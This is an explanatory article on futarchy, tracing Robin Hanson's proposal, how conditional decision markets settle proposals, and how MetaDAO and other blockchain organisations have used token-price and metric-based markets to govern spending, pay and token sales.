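# Futarchy in practice: how decision markets work, where they have governed, and whether they suit narrow parameters

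## What futarchy is and what it was meant to fix

Futarchy is a way of governing in which people choose a measure of success politically, then adopt the policies that traders in betting markets expect to raise it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed it in 2000 as a form of national government. No country has tried it. Most evidence of how it works in practice comes from blockchain organisations, which have experimented with it mostly on a small scale. Much of the practical debate is now about whether futarchy can be used to run a whole organisation or should be limited to setting a few numbers, such as a fee or an incentive rate, whose effects can be measured with a clear statistic.

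### From a forecast to a decision

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts whose payout depends on some future fact. Hanson first set out futarchy in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), and his 2007 revision of the paper explains such contracts using the 2008 American presidential election. A contract pays $1 if the Democrats win and nothing if they lose. Suppose it trades at 70 cents. Someone who puts the chance of a Democratic win at 80% expects 80 cents back for every 70 spent and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while someone who puts the chance at 60% has a reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and a price of 70 cents then serves as a rough collective estimate of 70%. Public exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have become popular only in recent years, as the host of the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets,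 with Robin Hanson* remarks.

In a conditional market, trades stand only if a stated event happens. Otherwise the exchange reverses them and returns everyone's money. In Hanson's example, the event is Hillary Clinton becoming the Democratic nominee, so traders need to consider only how the party would do with her as its candidate. A price of 60 cents means an estimated 60% chance of a Democratic win if Clinton is the nominee.

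Running the same market for each possible nominee produces a ranking. A party that consulted this ranking before choosing would have a decision market, a set of conditional markets whose prices determine or inform a choice. Something close to this has existed since 1996, when the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, ran contracts whose prices traders and researchers could combine into an expected vote share for each pairing of candidates. According to Hanson, the 1996 prices always showed some other Republican with a higher expected share than Bob Dole, whom the party nominated anyway. Dole lost, but nobody can check whether another nominee would have done better. Every decision market has this difficulty, because the options not chosen never produce a result.

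### Hanson's proposal

Hanson's slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Under his scheme elected representatives would write a formal definition of national welfare, something like an improved version of gross domestic product (GDP), and oversee agencies that measure it after the fact. They would no longer decide which policies serve it. For each proposed policy there would be two market estimates, one of welfare if the government adopts the policy and one of welfare if it does not. In Hanson's notation, *W* is measured welfare, *N* the new policy and *Q* the status quo, and the policy becomes law when the markets clearly estimate that

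E[*W* | *N*] > E[*W* | *Q*],

that is, when expected welfare given the new policy is higher than expected welfare given no change.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the rule with a numerical example in *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014). A government is deciding whether to bail out its banks, judging the result by GDP ten years later. Each contract pays $1 for every trillion dollars of that GDP. Over two weeks of trading, the contract conditional on a bailout averages $24.94, and the contract conditional on no bailout averages $26.20. Traders therefore expect GDP to be $1.26 trillion higher without the bailout, so the government decides against it.

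Hanson's rule includes the word "clearly" because prices are noisy and a tiny gap between them may mean nothing. As an illustration, he suggests that the gap should be at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. He also proposes a second market that could block a policy if traders expected it to lower welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. Traders who spotted a policy exploiting a loophole in the current definition could then bet that politicians would close the loophole. Existing laws would stay in force at the start, and markets would change them one proposal at a time.

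The case for all this rests on three assumptions, which Hanson states at the outset.

Hanson first argues that democracies fail largely because they do not gather information that somebody already has. He cites surveys in which only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress, and he notes that policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice. He concedes that ignorant voters need not produce bad policy, since random errors can cancel out in a large electorate and an informed minority can swing an election. His larger argument starts from the huge differences in growth between countries. He finds it hard to imagine that nations would adopt harmful policies so often if everyone knew the policies were harmful. This appeal to plausibility is probably the weakest step in his argument. A group that profits from a bad policy may already know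 what it does to everyone else, and more information will not change the group's mind. Hanson accepts that democracies also fail in other ways, but replies that futarchy could still help if it did not make those failures worse.

*Futarchy*, Hanson's short manifesto for the idea, argues against simply putting experts in charge, because experts with power might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. A market has no fixed list of experts. Anyone may trade, and those who overrate their own knowledge tend to lose money and drop out.

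This leads to the assumption that speculative markets are the best general institutions for pooling information, for which Hanson has more evidence. Racetrack odds improved on the predictions of racing experts, and orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. Election markets came closer than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, internal betting markets beat the official forecast of printer sales six times out of eight. The record is impressive, but these are all forecasts of quantities that someone would observe fairly soon, regardless of the forecast. Estimating what a policy would cause ten years out, compared with an alternative that nobody will ever see, is a different task. Hanson points out that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions such as expert committees, the obvious rival for that task.

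The remaining assumption is that people can judge success afterwards, or at least tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones. Hanson addresses his argument to fellow economists, who already recommend policies because statistical studies link them to higher GDP. Traders can read the same studies, and if they bet against a study's conclusion, they probably have a reason. So anyone willing to act on the study should be willing to act on the market price. This argument holds only if the measure of success is good enough to guide decisions, which is a harder condition for a government to meet than for an organisation with one narrow aim.

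Hanson did not claim to have shown that futarchy would work. He described his approach as an engineer's, and said that an engineer will gladly pursue an idea with a five percent chance of success if success would repay the cost thirty times over. In the 2007 version of the paper, he discusses thirty-three objections and then recommends starting with simulations and laboratory experiments, before trying futarchy in a corporation, then in a government agency such as a central bank, and only much later in a nation.

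### Smaller versions

The corporate version is older than futarchy. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, written in April 1996, Hanson proposed a second market in each company's shares, in which the exchange would cancel all trades unless the chief executive left within a year. The price in that market would show what traders thought the company would be worth under a different chief executive. If it stayed well above the ordinary share price, shareholders would have a public signal that the chief executive should go. The board could ignore the signal, though Hanson thought directors might come to fear lawsuits if they did.

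In the later paper he made this market binding. An imaginary company, OldTek, writes the market into its charter. Traders buy and sell OldTek shares in two markets, one on condition that the board dismisses the chief executive at the end of the quarter and the other on condition that it does not. If the best offer to buy in the dismissal market is above the best offer to sell in the other for 90% of the quarter's last week, the board must dismiss the chief executive within the next quarter. A junior employee who thinks the boss is ruining the firm can trade anonymously and profit from being right. The chief executive may trade too, but only under his own name, so that others can take his motives into account. According to FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, nobody had built such a market three decades after the original proposal.

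For governments, the mildest option is to let people trade on the likely effects of policies and leave officials free to use or ignore the prices. The version of Hanson's paper published in 2013 also includes an intermediate option, a market veto over bills. The legislature would still write and pass laws, but a bill would fail if market estimates of national welfare were clearly lower with it than without it. Because markets could only block bills, this would limit the damage from a mistaken price, but it would also give up much of what Hanson wanted, which was a way for good ideas to get past an uninterested legislature.

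### Why blockchain organisations took it up

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body whose treasury and rules run through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A DAO may manage a lending service, an exchange or a pot of money for grants. It usually issues a tradable token, and holders vote on proposals in proportion to the tokens they own, much as shareholders do. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) draws the parallel with the different classes of company shares. In a public DAO, anyone can get a vote by buying tokens or earning them through work. Holders who do not want to follow every proposal can often have a delegate vote on their behalf.

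Most holders of a DAO's tokens do not vote on its proposals. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, gathered records for 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026 and found that in the median DAO, recent proposals drew votes from about 4.3% of all existing tokens. This figure somewhat understates interest, because the total usually includes tokens in the DAO's own treasury, which nobody uses to vote. But *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAO democracy, also cites a low average participation rate of around 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations.

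Very few delegates hold most of the voting power that holders delegate, which is far from the broad participation that the word "decentralised" suggests. Among the 52 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues had delegate records, the largest delegate typically controlled about 42% of delegated votes, and the ten largest about 98%. Many DAOs also require a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a decision to count. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could make the calculation, a single delegate held enough votes to meet the quorum. That delegate could not necessarily pass a proposal alone, since other conditions may apply, and the data do not show whether large delegates act together.

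Buterin had made the connection with futarchy in 2014, before most of these organisations existed. A single voter has little reason to study a question because one vote has almost no chance of changing the result, whereas a trader who learns something that others have missed can make money from it at once. A large token holder's votes count in full every time, however poor the holder's judgement, but a large trader who is wrong loses money to the people on the other side and has less to trade with afterwards.

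DAOs were also convenient places to try it. Their tokens already traded, so the token price could serve as a measure of success, and their programs could move money without waiting for an official to act. In Buterin's sketch, a DAO would issue a batch of new tokens each round and give them to whichever proposal traders expected to raise the token's price most. The worst outcome, he wrote, was that one round's tokens would go to someone who squandered them. He concluded that futarchy would suit large decisions better than fine-grained ones, because a trader who disagrees with the market about a minor policy has to take on a large risk about the organisation's whole future to profit from the policy's small effect. That objection applies to using futarchy for single parameters.

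A DAO that replaces votes with markets can still depend on a few intermediaries. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) treats futarchy as a possible remedy for the defects of DAO voting, but warns that a handful of parties may decide how a given market works and what values it serves, even if token holders approve the design in a routine vote. Token holders who don't have time to vote may not have time to trade either.

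### Token price or metric, binding or advisory

Two differences between designs matter for almost everything that follows. The first is how they measure success. **Token-price futarchy** uses the market price of the organisation's token, as OldTek used its share price. Nobody has to define or report anything, because the price is always available, but the organisation commits itself to whatever traders in its token value. **Metric-based futarchy** uses some other chosen statistic, such as Hanson's national welfare. For a blockchain protocol (software through which users lend, trade or store assets), a common choice is total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets users have deposited in it. A metric can better reflect what people want from a decision, but somebody has to choose it, wait for it and report it honestly.

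Decision markets also differ in whether their prices decide or advise. In **binding markets**, the policy goes ahead if the price condition holds, and in a DAO a program can carry it out automatically. **Advisory markets** only inform the people who decide. They are often the cautious choice for a first trial, but Hanson noticed that leaving the decision to people can distort the prices. If a board knows more than the traders do, its decision to keep a chief executive is a sign that it has seen something good. Traders will therefore pay more for shares on condition that the executive stays, even when their own information suggests that the company would be better off without him. Hanson saw two solutions, which were to get the insiders to trade, so that prices reflect what they know, or to let the market decide.

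## How conditional trades become a decision

In Hanson's design, an exchange cancels the trades in whichever conditional market's condition is not met. On a blockchain, where a token may change hands many times in an hour, reversing trades one at a time would be impractical. Programs get the same result by splitting each asset, before anyone trades it, into one version that can be redeemed if the proposal passes and another that can be redeemed if it fails.

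### One proposal from start to finish

*Security Peer Review* (Reith and Slusallek, 2024), a security audit of the programs behind MetaDAO, contains one of the clearest descriptions of the process. MetaDAO is an organisation on the Solana blockchain that decides proposals by trading instead of voting. It measures success by the price of its own token, META.

Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* illustrates the steps with a hypothetical organisation, InflationDAO, that pays its users tens of millions in rewards every week. The rewards helped it grow at first but are now draining its treasury. A contributor proposes cutting them by 70%, with a passing threshold of 3%. Suppose InflationDAO's token trades at $1.00 when she files the proposal.

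Her filing includes the instructions that a program will carry out if the proposal passes. It also opens a pass market, a fail market and two vaults, one for the organisation's token and one for USDC, a digital currency worth a dollar. Anyone who deposits a token receives one pass token and one fail token, and anyone who deposits a dollar receives one pass dollar and one fail dollar. Pass tokens trade against pass dollars, and fail tokens trade against fail dollars. Splitting an asset this way creates no new value, according to MetaDAO's guide for newcomers, because only one version will end up backed by the original asset. Anyone who holds a matching pair can merge it back into that asset.

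Trading then runs for a fixed window, typically a few days. During this time a program records the time-weighted average price (TWAP) in each market, in which a price that lasts two hours counts twice as much as a price that lasts one. The average in the pass market is the pass price, and the average in the fail market is the fail price. When the window closes, the proposal passes if

pass price > (1 + *t*) × fail price,

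where *t* is the passing threshold. Suppose the pass price is $1.04 and the fail price is $1.00. With a threshold of 3%, the pass price has to be above $1.03, so InflationDAO cuts its rewards. The token's ordinary price does not appear in the formula. If the fail price had been $1.02, the pass price would have needed to be above $1.0506, and $1.04 would not have been enough.

Any user can then trigger the program that settles the markets and carries out the instructions. Pass tokens and pass dollars convert one for one into ordinary tokens and dollars, while fail tokens and fail dollars become worthless. This reverses the trades in the fail market. Someone who traded only there still has all the pass tokens and pass dollars from the original split, so they get back exactly what they deposited.

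The reversal depends on who can declare the result. Reith and Slusallek found that in the version they first examined, all of an organisation's proposals shared one authority for settling the vaults. Someone could therefore have written a proposal with instructions to settle a different proposal as passed or failed, regardless of that proposal's prices. MetaDAO fixed this by giving each proposal its own authority. According to Blockworks, any three of a group of six MetaDAO key holders can still remove or cancel a proposal before execution.

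### What the buyer and the seller end up with

Suppose one person deposits $1,040, another deposits 1,000 tokens, and the first buys 1,000 pass tokens from the second at $1.04 each. The table shows the outcome for each person, ignoring fees. Gains and losses are relative to making no trade.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $1,040 | 1,000 tokens |
| After splitting | 1,040 pass dollars and 1,040 fail dollars | 1,000 pass tokens and 1,000 fail tokens |
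| After the trade | 1,000 pass tokens and 1,040 fail dollars | 1,040 pass dollars and 1,000 fail tokens |
| Holdings if the proposal passes | 1,000 tokens | $1,040 |
| Result if the token is later worth $1.10 | Gains $60 | Loses $60 |
| Result if the token is later worth $1.00 | Loses $40 | Gains $40 |
| Holdings if the proposal fails | $1,040 | 1,000 tokens |
| Result if the proposal fails | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

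The buyer makes money if the token is worth more than $1.04 after the cut. If the proposal fails, the seller's tokens may still rise or fall in value, as they would have without the trade.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on Ethereum's research forum, describes selling pass tokens as a conditional exit, because the seller is arranging to swap tokens for dollars if the proposal passes. This is not quite the same as voting against the proposal. A holder might think the cut slightly harmful and still prefer the token to $1.04, and their doubts don't affect the price unless they sell. The doubts of people with no tokens to sell don't affect it either, unless the market lets them bet against the token without owning it.

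A committed supporter would trade in both markets, buying pass tokens and selling fail tokens. If they deposited $1,040 and 1,000 tokens, they could use all the pass dollars to buy 1,000 more pass tokens at $1.04, and sell all 1,000 fail tokens at $1.00. They would finish with 2,000 tokens if the proposal passed, or $2,040 if it failed. A single deposit is enough for both trades because only one of them can take effect.

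The ordinary token price should also move while the markets are open. Suppose it stayed at $1.00. A trader could buy a token, split it, and sell the pass token for 1.04 pass dollars and the fail token for one fail dollar. The trader would end up with either $1.04 or $1.00, having paid $1.00, and so could gain but not lose. Purchases like this push the ordinary price up to somewhere between the two conditional prices. If traders thought the proposal had a 75% chance of passing, it would settle near

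0.75 × $1.04 + 0.25 × $1.00 = $1.03.

kas.eth (2026), in *GIP-145*, a proposal for a trial at another organisation, GnosisDAO, allowed up to 5% of the trial's funds to go into markets on whether proposals would pass. A visible estimate of that chance makes it easier to spot when the ordinary price and the conditional prices are out of line.

The organisation now has a 4% gap and a rule for acting on it. Treating the gap as the effect of the cut requires a further assumption, which can fail even if every trader is well informed.

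### Betting on a statistic

In metric-based futarchy, traders bet on a number such as total value locked (TVL), which nobody can deposit in a vault. The usual solution is a pair of tokens, UP and DOWN, whose payouts depend on where the number lands in a fixed range. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how blockchain prediction markets work, give the formula, though they use the names "long" and "short". If the range runs from *a* to *b* and the number turns out to be *X*, then

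UP = (*X* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*), and DOWN = 1 − UP.

UP pays nothing if *X* is at or below *a* and a full dollar if *X* is at or above *b*. DOWN pays the rest of the dollar. Because one UP and one DOWN together always pay a dollar, a program can safely create the pair in exchange for a dollar.

Suppose a lending protocol is considering a higher reward rate for depositors and will judge the result by its total value locked (TVL) 90 days later. The market's range for TVL is $80 million to $180 million. A trader's dollar splits into a pass dollar and a fail dollar. The pass dollar can then split into a pass UP and a pass DOWN, and the fail dollar into a fail UP and a fail DOWN. Many of these markets split deposits with a program from Gnosis, the company behind GnosisDAO. *Conditional Tokens*, Gnosis' developer guide, shows how to divide a deposit into one token for each possible outcome.

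Say that UP averages 45 cents in the pass market and 38 cents in the fail market. Each cent stands for $1 million of TVL, so traders expect $125 million with the higher rate and $118 million without it. If the threshold is $5 million, the $7 million difference is enough and the protocol raises the rate. Ninety days later TVL is $130 million, and UP pays

(130 − 80) / (180 − 80) = $0.50.

Someone who bought 1,000 pass UP tokens for $450 now receives $500, a gain of $50. Someone who bought 1,000 pass DOWN tokens for $550 also receives $500, a loss of $50. If the protocol had kept the old rate, both would have got their money back through their fail dollars.

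A trader in the pass market for the reward rate has to wait 90 days for a payout or find someone willing to buy the position, whereas InflationDAO's traders receive ordinary tokens as soon as the proposal passes and can sell them the same day. An oracle also has to report the result, which is simple for a figure like TVL that a program can read from the blockchain, but harder for anything that happens off it.

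The choice of range also matters. A very wide range makes real differences hard to see. If the range ran from zero to $1 billion, the same $7 million difference would be worth only 0.7 cents, which could easily be smaller than the gap between buying and selling prices. A narrow range cuts off extreme results, so a proposal with a small chance of a very large success will look worse than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the higher rate will bring TVL to $280 million. UP pays no more at $280 million than at $180 million, so its price leaves out $10 million of expected TVL, more than the $7 million difference that decided the example.

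Rahman and colleagues report that such contracts are rare in practice. Polymarket divides a quantity into bands and runs a yes-or-no market on each, partly because the code for range contracts has been tested less and partly to avoid disputes about tiny differences in the final figure. But a trader who correctly expects a candidate to win between 49% and 51% of the vote may have to buy two neighbouring bands, knowing that one of them will pay nothing.

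### Who takes the other side

Each proposal opens new markets that close within days or months. Someone has to be willing to trade in them, or a person who knows something useful will have nobody to trade with.

An order book, like the one on a stock exchange, lists offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trade happens when an offer to buy matches an offer to sell, and the market's operator takes no risk. But a trader has to wait until someone else takes the other side. MetaDAO began with an order book, which Reith and Slusallek say led to liquidity problems. By the time of their audit, MetaDAO had moved to an automated market maker.

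An automated market maker is a pool of two assets that anyone can trade with at a price set by a formula. In MetaDAO's version, the formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pass pool has 100,000 pass tokens and 100,000 pass dollars, which gives a price of $1.00. A buyer adds pass dollars and takes out pass tokens, so each further token costs more. To move the price to $1.04, the buyer has to spend about 1,980 pass dollars for about 1,942 pass tokens, an average of just under $1.02 each. The same price move in a pool ten times as large would take ten times as much money.

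The people who fund the pool earn fees, but they lose out when the price moves a long way, because the pool keeps selling whichever asset is rising. In this example, the pool at $1.04 is worth about $39 less than the original tokens and dollars would have been. If the price doubled, the difference would be about $17,000. In GIP-145, kas.eth points out that someone who splits their assets and funds both the pass pool and the fail pool runs the same risk as in an ordinary pool for the same token, since only one of the two pools will count.

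Funding a pool is riskier with UP and DOWN tokens than with pass tokens and pass dollars. When a proposal passes or fails, the pass tokens and pass dollars in a pool either all become redeemable or all become worthless. The dollar value of an UP token can jump whenever news arrives about the statistic. Rahman and colleagues warn that traders can drain a pool at the old price faster than its funders can withdraw their money. Paradigm, an investment firm, has designed a pool that shrinks as the settlement date approaches, but this helps less when the news comes without warning.

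*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) introduced a different kind of automated trader, the market scoring rule. An ordinary scoring rule pays a forecaster according to how accurate the forecast turns out to be. This works well for one person, but paying a whole crowd this way would be expensive. Under a market scoring rule, each trader changes the current forecast and receives a payment for the change. The rule acts as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule when there is only one, so a market with a single informed trader can still produce a forecast.

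The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. An operator sells tokens on *n* possible outcomes, exactly one of which will pay a dollar. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the numbers of tokens sold so far, the cost function is

*C* = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + … + exp(*qₙ*/*b*)).

A buyer pays the value of *C* after the purchase minus its value before. The current price of outcome *i* is exp(*qᵢ*/*b*) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the prices always add up to one dollar. The operator chooses *b*, which sets how much people can trade without moving the price far.

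If an UP and a DOWN token both start at 50 cents and *b* = 1,000, buying 200 UP tokens costs about $105 and moves the UP price to about 55 cents. The buyer receives $200, a gain of $95, if the statistic ends at the top of its range, and loses the $105 if it ends at the bottom. With *b* = 10,000, the same purchase would move the price only to 50.5 cents.

The operator may lose money, but there is a limit to how much. Before anyone trades, every *q* is zero and *C* equals *b* ln *n*. After trading, the operator has collected *C* − *b* ln *n* and owes *qᵢ* if outcome *i* happens. Since the sum inside the logarithm includes exp(*qᵢ*/*b*), *C* can never be less than *qᵢ*. The operator's loss therefore cannot be more than

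*b* ln *n*.

For two outcomes and *b* = 1,000, this comes to $693. The limit also holds for UP and DOWN tokens that each pay part of a dollar, because their combined payout is always between the two extremes. The loss is best seen as payment for information, and it is largest when traders move the forecast from 50% to certainty and turn out to be right.

Splitting also limits this cost. An operator can split $693 into 693 pass dollars and 693 fail dollars and use them to fund a market in each branch. Only one of those markets will count, so the operator still loses at most $693.

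The logarithmic form is also useful for conditional bets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that only this form keeps a bet on one event given another from changing the probability of the event it is conditional on. In a market that covers both questions, a bet on TVL given the higher reward rate would not change the estimated chance of the higher rate.

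The operator still has to choose the starting prices and *b*, and pay for the subsidy. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024), a talk for Butter, a company that builds metric-based markets, lists two drawbacks of scoring rules: they are costly, and they "require full support over outcomes". For a decision market, this means every option must keep some chance of being chosen, since traders gain nothing by correcting the forecast for an option that has none. The rule also needs a fixed set of outcomes or a fixed range, so it suits UP and DOWN tokens better than an organisation's own token, whose price has no upper limit.

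### Choosing the window, the average and the threshold

A long trading window gives people time to notice a proposal, study it and correct a bad price. It also makes a false price expensive to maintain, because the manipulator has to keep trading with everyone who disagrees. But it ties up traders' money, delays the decision and can limit how many decisions are made. According to *MetaDAO*, Solana Compass' profile of the organisation, trading on its platform lasts three days and each project can have only one live proposal at a time, so a project could decide at most about 120 proposals a year.

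*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* points out that when trading lasts only a few days, the pass price moves mostly on news about the proposal and less on general swings in the token. This makes trading less risky for people who have studied the proposal. It also makes it more attractive to buy pass tokens cheaply and set an automatic order to sell them near the threshold, which can be profitable whether or not the proposal is good.

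The reason for using an average is that a last-minute purchase would otherwise be enough to settle the decision. Overlay's *Note 2*, part of the documentation for a blockchain trading protocol, has the arithmetic. If someone raises the price by a fraction *ε* for *ν* of the Δ periods in the window, the average rises by

(*ν*/Δ) × *ε*.

A three-day window has 4,320 minutes, so a manipulator who pushes the pass price up by 50% for the last ten minutes raises the average by only about 0.12%. To raise the average by 4% by acting only in the final hour, they would have to hold the price at nearly four times its normal level.

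In a small pool, though, the price can briefly spike so high that it shifts the average. If it multiplied by 100 for one minute, the three-day average would rise by about 2.3%. Designers therefore often limit how fast the recorded price can move. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* gives a typical limit of 1% to 5% of the token's ordinary price per minute. With a 1% limit, the one-minute spike would have almost no effect, but the recorded price could still catch up with a genuine 12% rise in about twelve minutes.

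The average itself responds much more slowly to real news. Suppose the pass price and the fail price are both $1.00 for the first 60 hours, and then InflationDAO's contributor publishes convincing new evidence that moves the pass price to $1.12 for the remaining 12. The average pass price is only $1.02, so the proposal fails, even though traders by then expect it to raise the token's value by 12%. Somebody would have to propose it again. Hanson's rule for the imaginary company OldTek has a similar weakness, because it counts how much of the final week one price spends above the other and ignores the size of the gap, whether that gap comes from a brief spike or a real improvement.

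The window also has to end exactly on time. Reith and Slusallek found that MetaDAO's program kept updating the average after the official close, until someone triggered the settlement. A large price move before a late settlement could turn a pass into a fail or the reverse. They recommended stopping the updates at the close, but MetaDAO accepted the risk for the time being.

A threshold filters out meaningless gaps between the two prices and also makes manipulation more expensive. In one example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a consultant asks for $1 million for work the organisation does not need. The fail price is $1.00, and a pass token is really worth $0.98. Without a threshold, the consultant would have to hold the pass price at about $1.00 and would lose 2 cents on every token bought. With a 2% threshold, the consultant has to hold it at $1.02, which doubles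 the loss to 4 cents. If other traders sell 10 million pass tokens at that price, the consultant loses $400,000, so a threshold this size does not prevent the attack, because the $1 million fee is still well worth that loss.

This protection also blocks good proposals with small effects. If all of an organisation's tokens are worth $10 million, a 3% threshold blocks any proposal that traders expect to add less than $300,000. Most single changes to a fee or an incentive rate would probably add less than that. A threshold can also be negative. Solana Compass reports that the default on MetaDAO's platform is 3% for outsiders and −3% for a project's own team. At a $10 million project, the team could pass a proposal that traders expected to destroy almost $300,000 of value.

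### Who may propose

Part of futarchy's appeal was that anyone could make a proposal, so an outsider with a good idea would not need allies on a committee. But each proposal takes up traders' attention and needs money in its markets, and a bad one might pass unnoticed.

A common compromise is to let anyone propose, but require a stake or deposit first. MetaDAO requires a stake of META, according to a European disclosure document, Crypto Risk Metrics' *White paper drafted under the European Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2026). For projects on the platform, Solana Compass says the stake involves no lock-up or penalty. It therefore discourages spam from people who own few tokens, but costs a large holder almost nothing. In the version that Reith and Slusallek audited, proposers instead had to put their own money into the two pools and leave it there until the end. This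 gave traders something to trade against, but contributors without savings needed a backer.

*Practical Futarchy Setup*, another design from Ethereum's research forum, would sell the right to propose. In each round, people bid for a batch of tokens, and the winner chooses the proposal. The tokens become real only if that proposal passes. Part of the winning bid funds a market on whether it will pass. The highest bidder probably expects to succeed, so the proposals with the best chance of passing should come first. But the highest bidder may not have the best idea, and a proposer who stands to receive a large payment from the treasury can afford to bid a lot.

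The remaining option is to have people check proposals before trading begins. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues for this because some harmful proposals can get past any of the price rules. A proposer may leave out important details so that sceptics are afraid to bet against the proposal, or threaten to harm the organisation if the proposal is rejected. Reviewers could reject such proposals, but they could also approve harmful proposals of their own and block attempts to reverse them.

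## Token price as the measure: MetaDAO and the organisations on its platform

MetaDAO is the largest test so far of binding token-price futarchy, which Hanson imagined for OldTek. Since November 2023 it has used conditional markets to decide how it spends money, pays its founders and issues tokens, and it offers the same system to other organisations on Solana. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* estimated in October 2026 that decision markets, on MetaDAO and elsewhere, governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, or about $2.3 million each on average. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, has a commercial interest in MetaDAO. It is one of two firms that MetaDAO keeps on retainer to trade META, according to MetaDAO's 2026 disclosure filing, which Blockworks published.

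### How the rules changed

Kollan House, also known as Nallok, and a developer who uses the pseudonym Proph3t founded MetaDAO. At the launch they created a million META tokens. They gave 9,375 to 94 early participants and 625 to themselves, and put the rest in a treasury that could be spent only through market decisions. In March 2024 traders approved a proposal to destroy about 970,000 of the treasury's tokens. So few remained that a single META later cost hundreds of dollars. In 2025 MetaDAO replaced each old token with 1,000 new ones, so a 2024 price of $400 is equivalent to 40 cents per new token.

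Proph3t explains in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* that the first markets ran for five days and the option with the higher average price won. The table shows how the rules have changed since. In the latest change, in late 2025, MetaDAO introduced a pool for both ordinary trading and decisions. When a proposal goes live, half of the project's ordinary pool moves into the pass and fail markets, so proposers no longer need capital of their own.

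| | At launch | After the move to automated pools | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading window | Five days | Three days by default | Three days by default |
| Source of liquidity | Traders' own offers | The proposer's money | Half of the project's ordinary pool |
| Condition for passing | Higher average price in the pass market | Pass price at least 3% above fail price | At least 3% above for outsiders, no more than 3% below for the team |

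These pools are still small. According to the filing, META's pool held about 299,000 META and $925,000 in spring 2026. If half of that moved into the markets for a decision, and the pool kept the product of the two amounts constant, someone could raise the pass price by 3% with about $7,000, but they would have to hold it there for three days.

### Decisions about MetaDAO's own money

MetaDAO's system gained its reputation for resisting manipulation from a contest over Proposal 6 in its first months. According to Galaxy, one person allegedly spent a quarter of a million dollars trying to pass the proposal, which other traders considered harmful, but it failed. The person may have lost much less than that, because the proposal's failure reversed any purchases in the pass market.

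In May 2024 traders approved a pay plan that gives the founders a salary of $90,000 a year and a four-year token package. The package grants them 2% of the token supply for each $1 billion of META's market value, up to 10% at $5 billion. The tokens would be worth about $20 million at the first step and $500 million at the last. In July 2026 META's market value was about $108 million, roughly a tenth of what the first step requires.

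When the measure of success is the token price, a package like this is easy to approve, because holders give up tokens only after the price has risen enormously. But traders in the fail market also had to consider what MetaDAO would be worth if its founders went unpaid and left. Because of that risk, a team that an organisation can't replace has an advantage in any market about its own pay.

Two months later the founders asked to sell about $2 million of META to pay for engineers, an office and other costs. META traded at $435 in the pass market and $386 in the fail market (Cryptonewz, 2024), a gap of almost 13%, and the sale went ahead. It raised $2.2 million from the investment firm Paradigm and a group of individual investors. With roughly 20,000 tokens at the time, the $49 gap meant traders expected the sale to make MetaDAO's holders about $1 million better off, even after sharing ownership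 with the new investors.

In October 2025 traders rejected a $6 million sale of new META tokens to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant. According to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, each firm would have bought $3 million of META at $4.08 a token, 30–40% below the market price during the trading window. The new tokens would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%. Selling 7% of the enlarged supply at a 30% discount would have cost each token about 0.07 × 0.30, or 2% of its value, so the firms' money and help would have had to add more than that for holders to gain. MetaDAO already had enough cash for about two years. Traders exchanged $878,800 in the proposal's two markets.

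Later that month traders approved a different proposal, which let the team sell up to 2 million META privately as long as it published each sale within 24 hours. Paradigm, Variant and others bought $10 million worth. The filing lists about 1.3 million tokens sold in 2025 after the token replacement. If those are the same sales, the buyers paid about $7.70 per token. MetaDAO raised $4 million more than it would have under the rejected deal while issuing fewer tokens.

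Some of that was luck. META rose more than fivefold around this time on news of the new trading pool, according to Pine Analytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Still, traders were right that the first offer was too cheap. The second proposal also returned part of the decision to people. Jon Charbonneau of DBA had concluded that the team shouldn't post exact terms for the market to judge. He suggested that it set limits on the price and then negotiate, much as a company's board does when it issues shares. House agreed that negotiators should have room to work in private. On a question as narrow as the price of one sale, both preferred the market to approve a mandate and negotiators to set the figure.

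### Ownership coins

MetaDAO's traders at first rejected a launch platform, the kind of business that now defines the organisation. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* recounts how a proposal to build one called Futard.io failed. In early 2025 the traders approved a launch platform where new projects could raise money by selling tokens and then run under futarchy from the first day.

Galaxy describes the problem the platform was meant to solve. A typical crypto project has both a company and a DAO. The company owns the software, signs the contracts and may collect the revenue, while holders of the DAO's token can vote on some matters but have no claim on what the company owns or earns. If the team loses interest or spends the money badly, holders can do little. The split also undermines token-price futarchy, because a decision that greatly helps the company may do nothing for the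 token, leaving traders no reason to bet on it.

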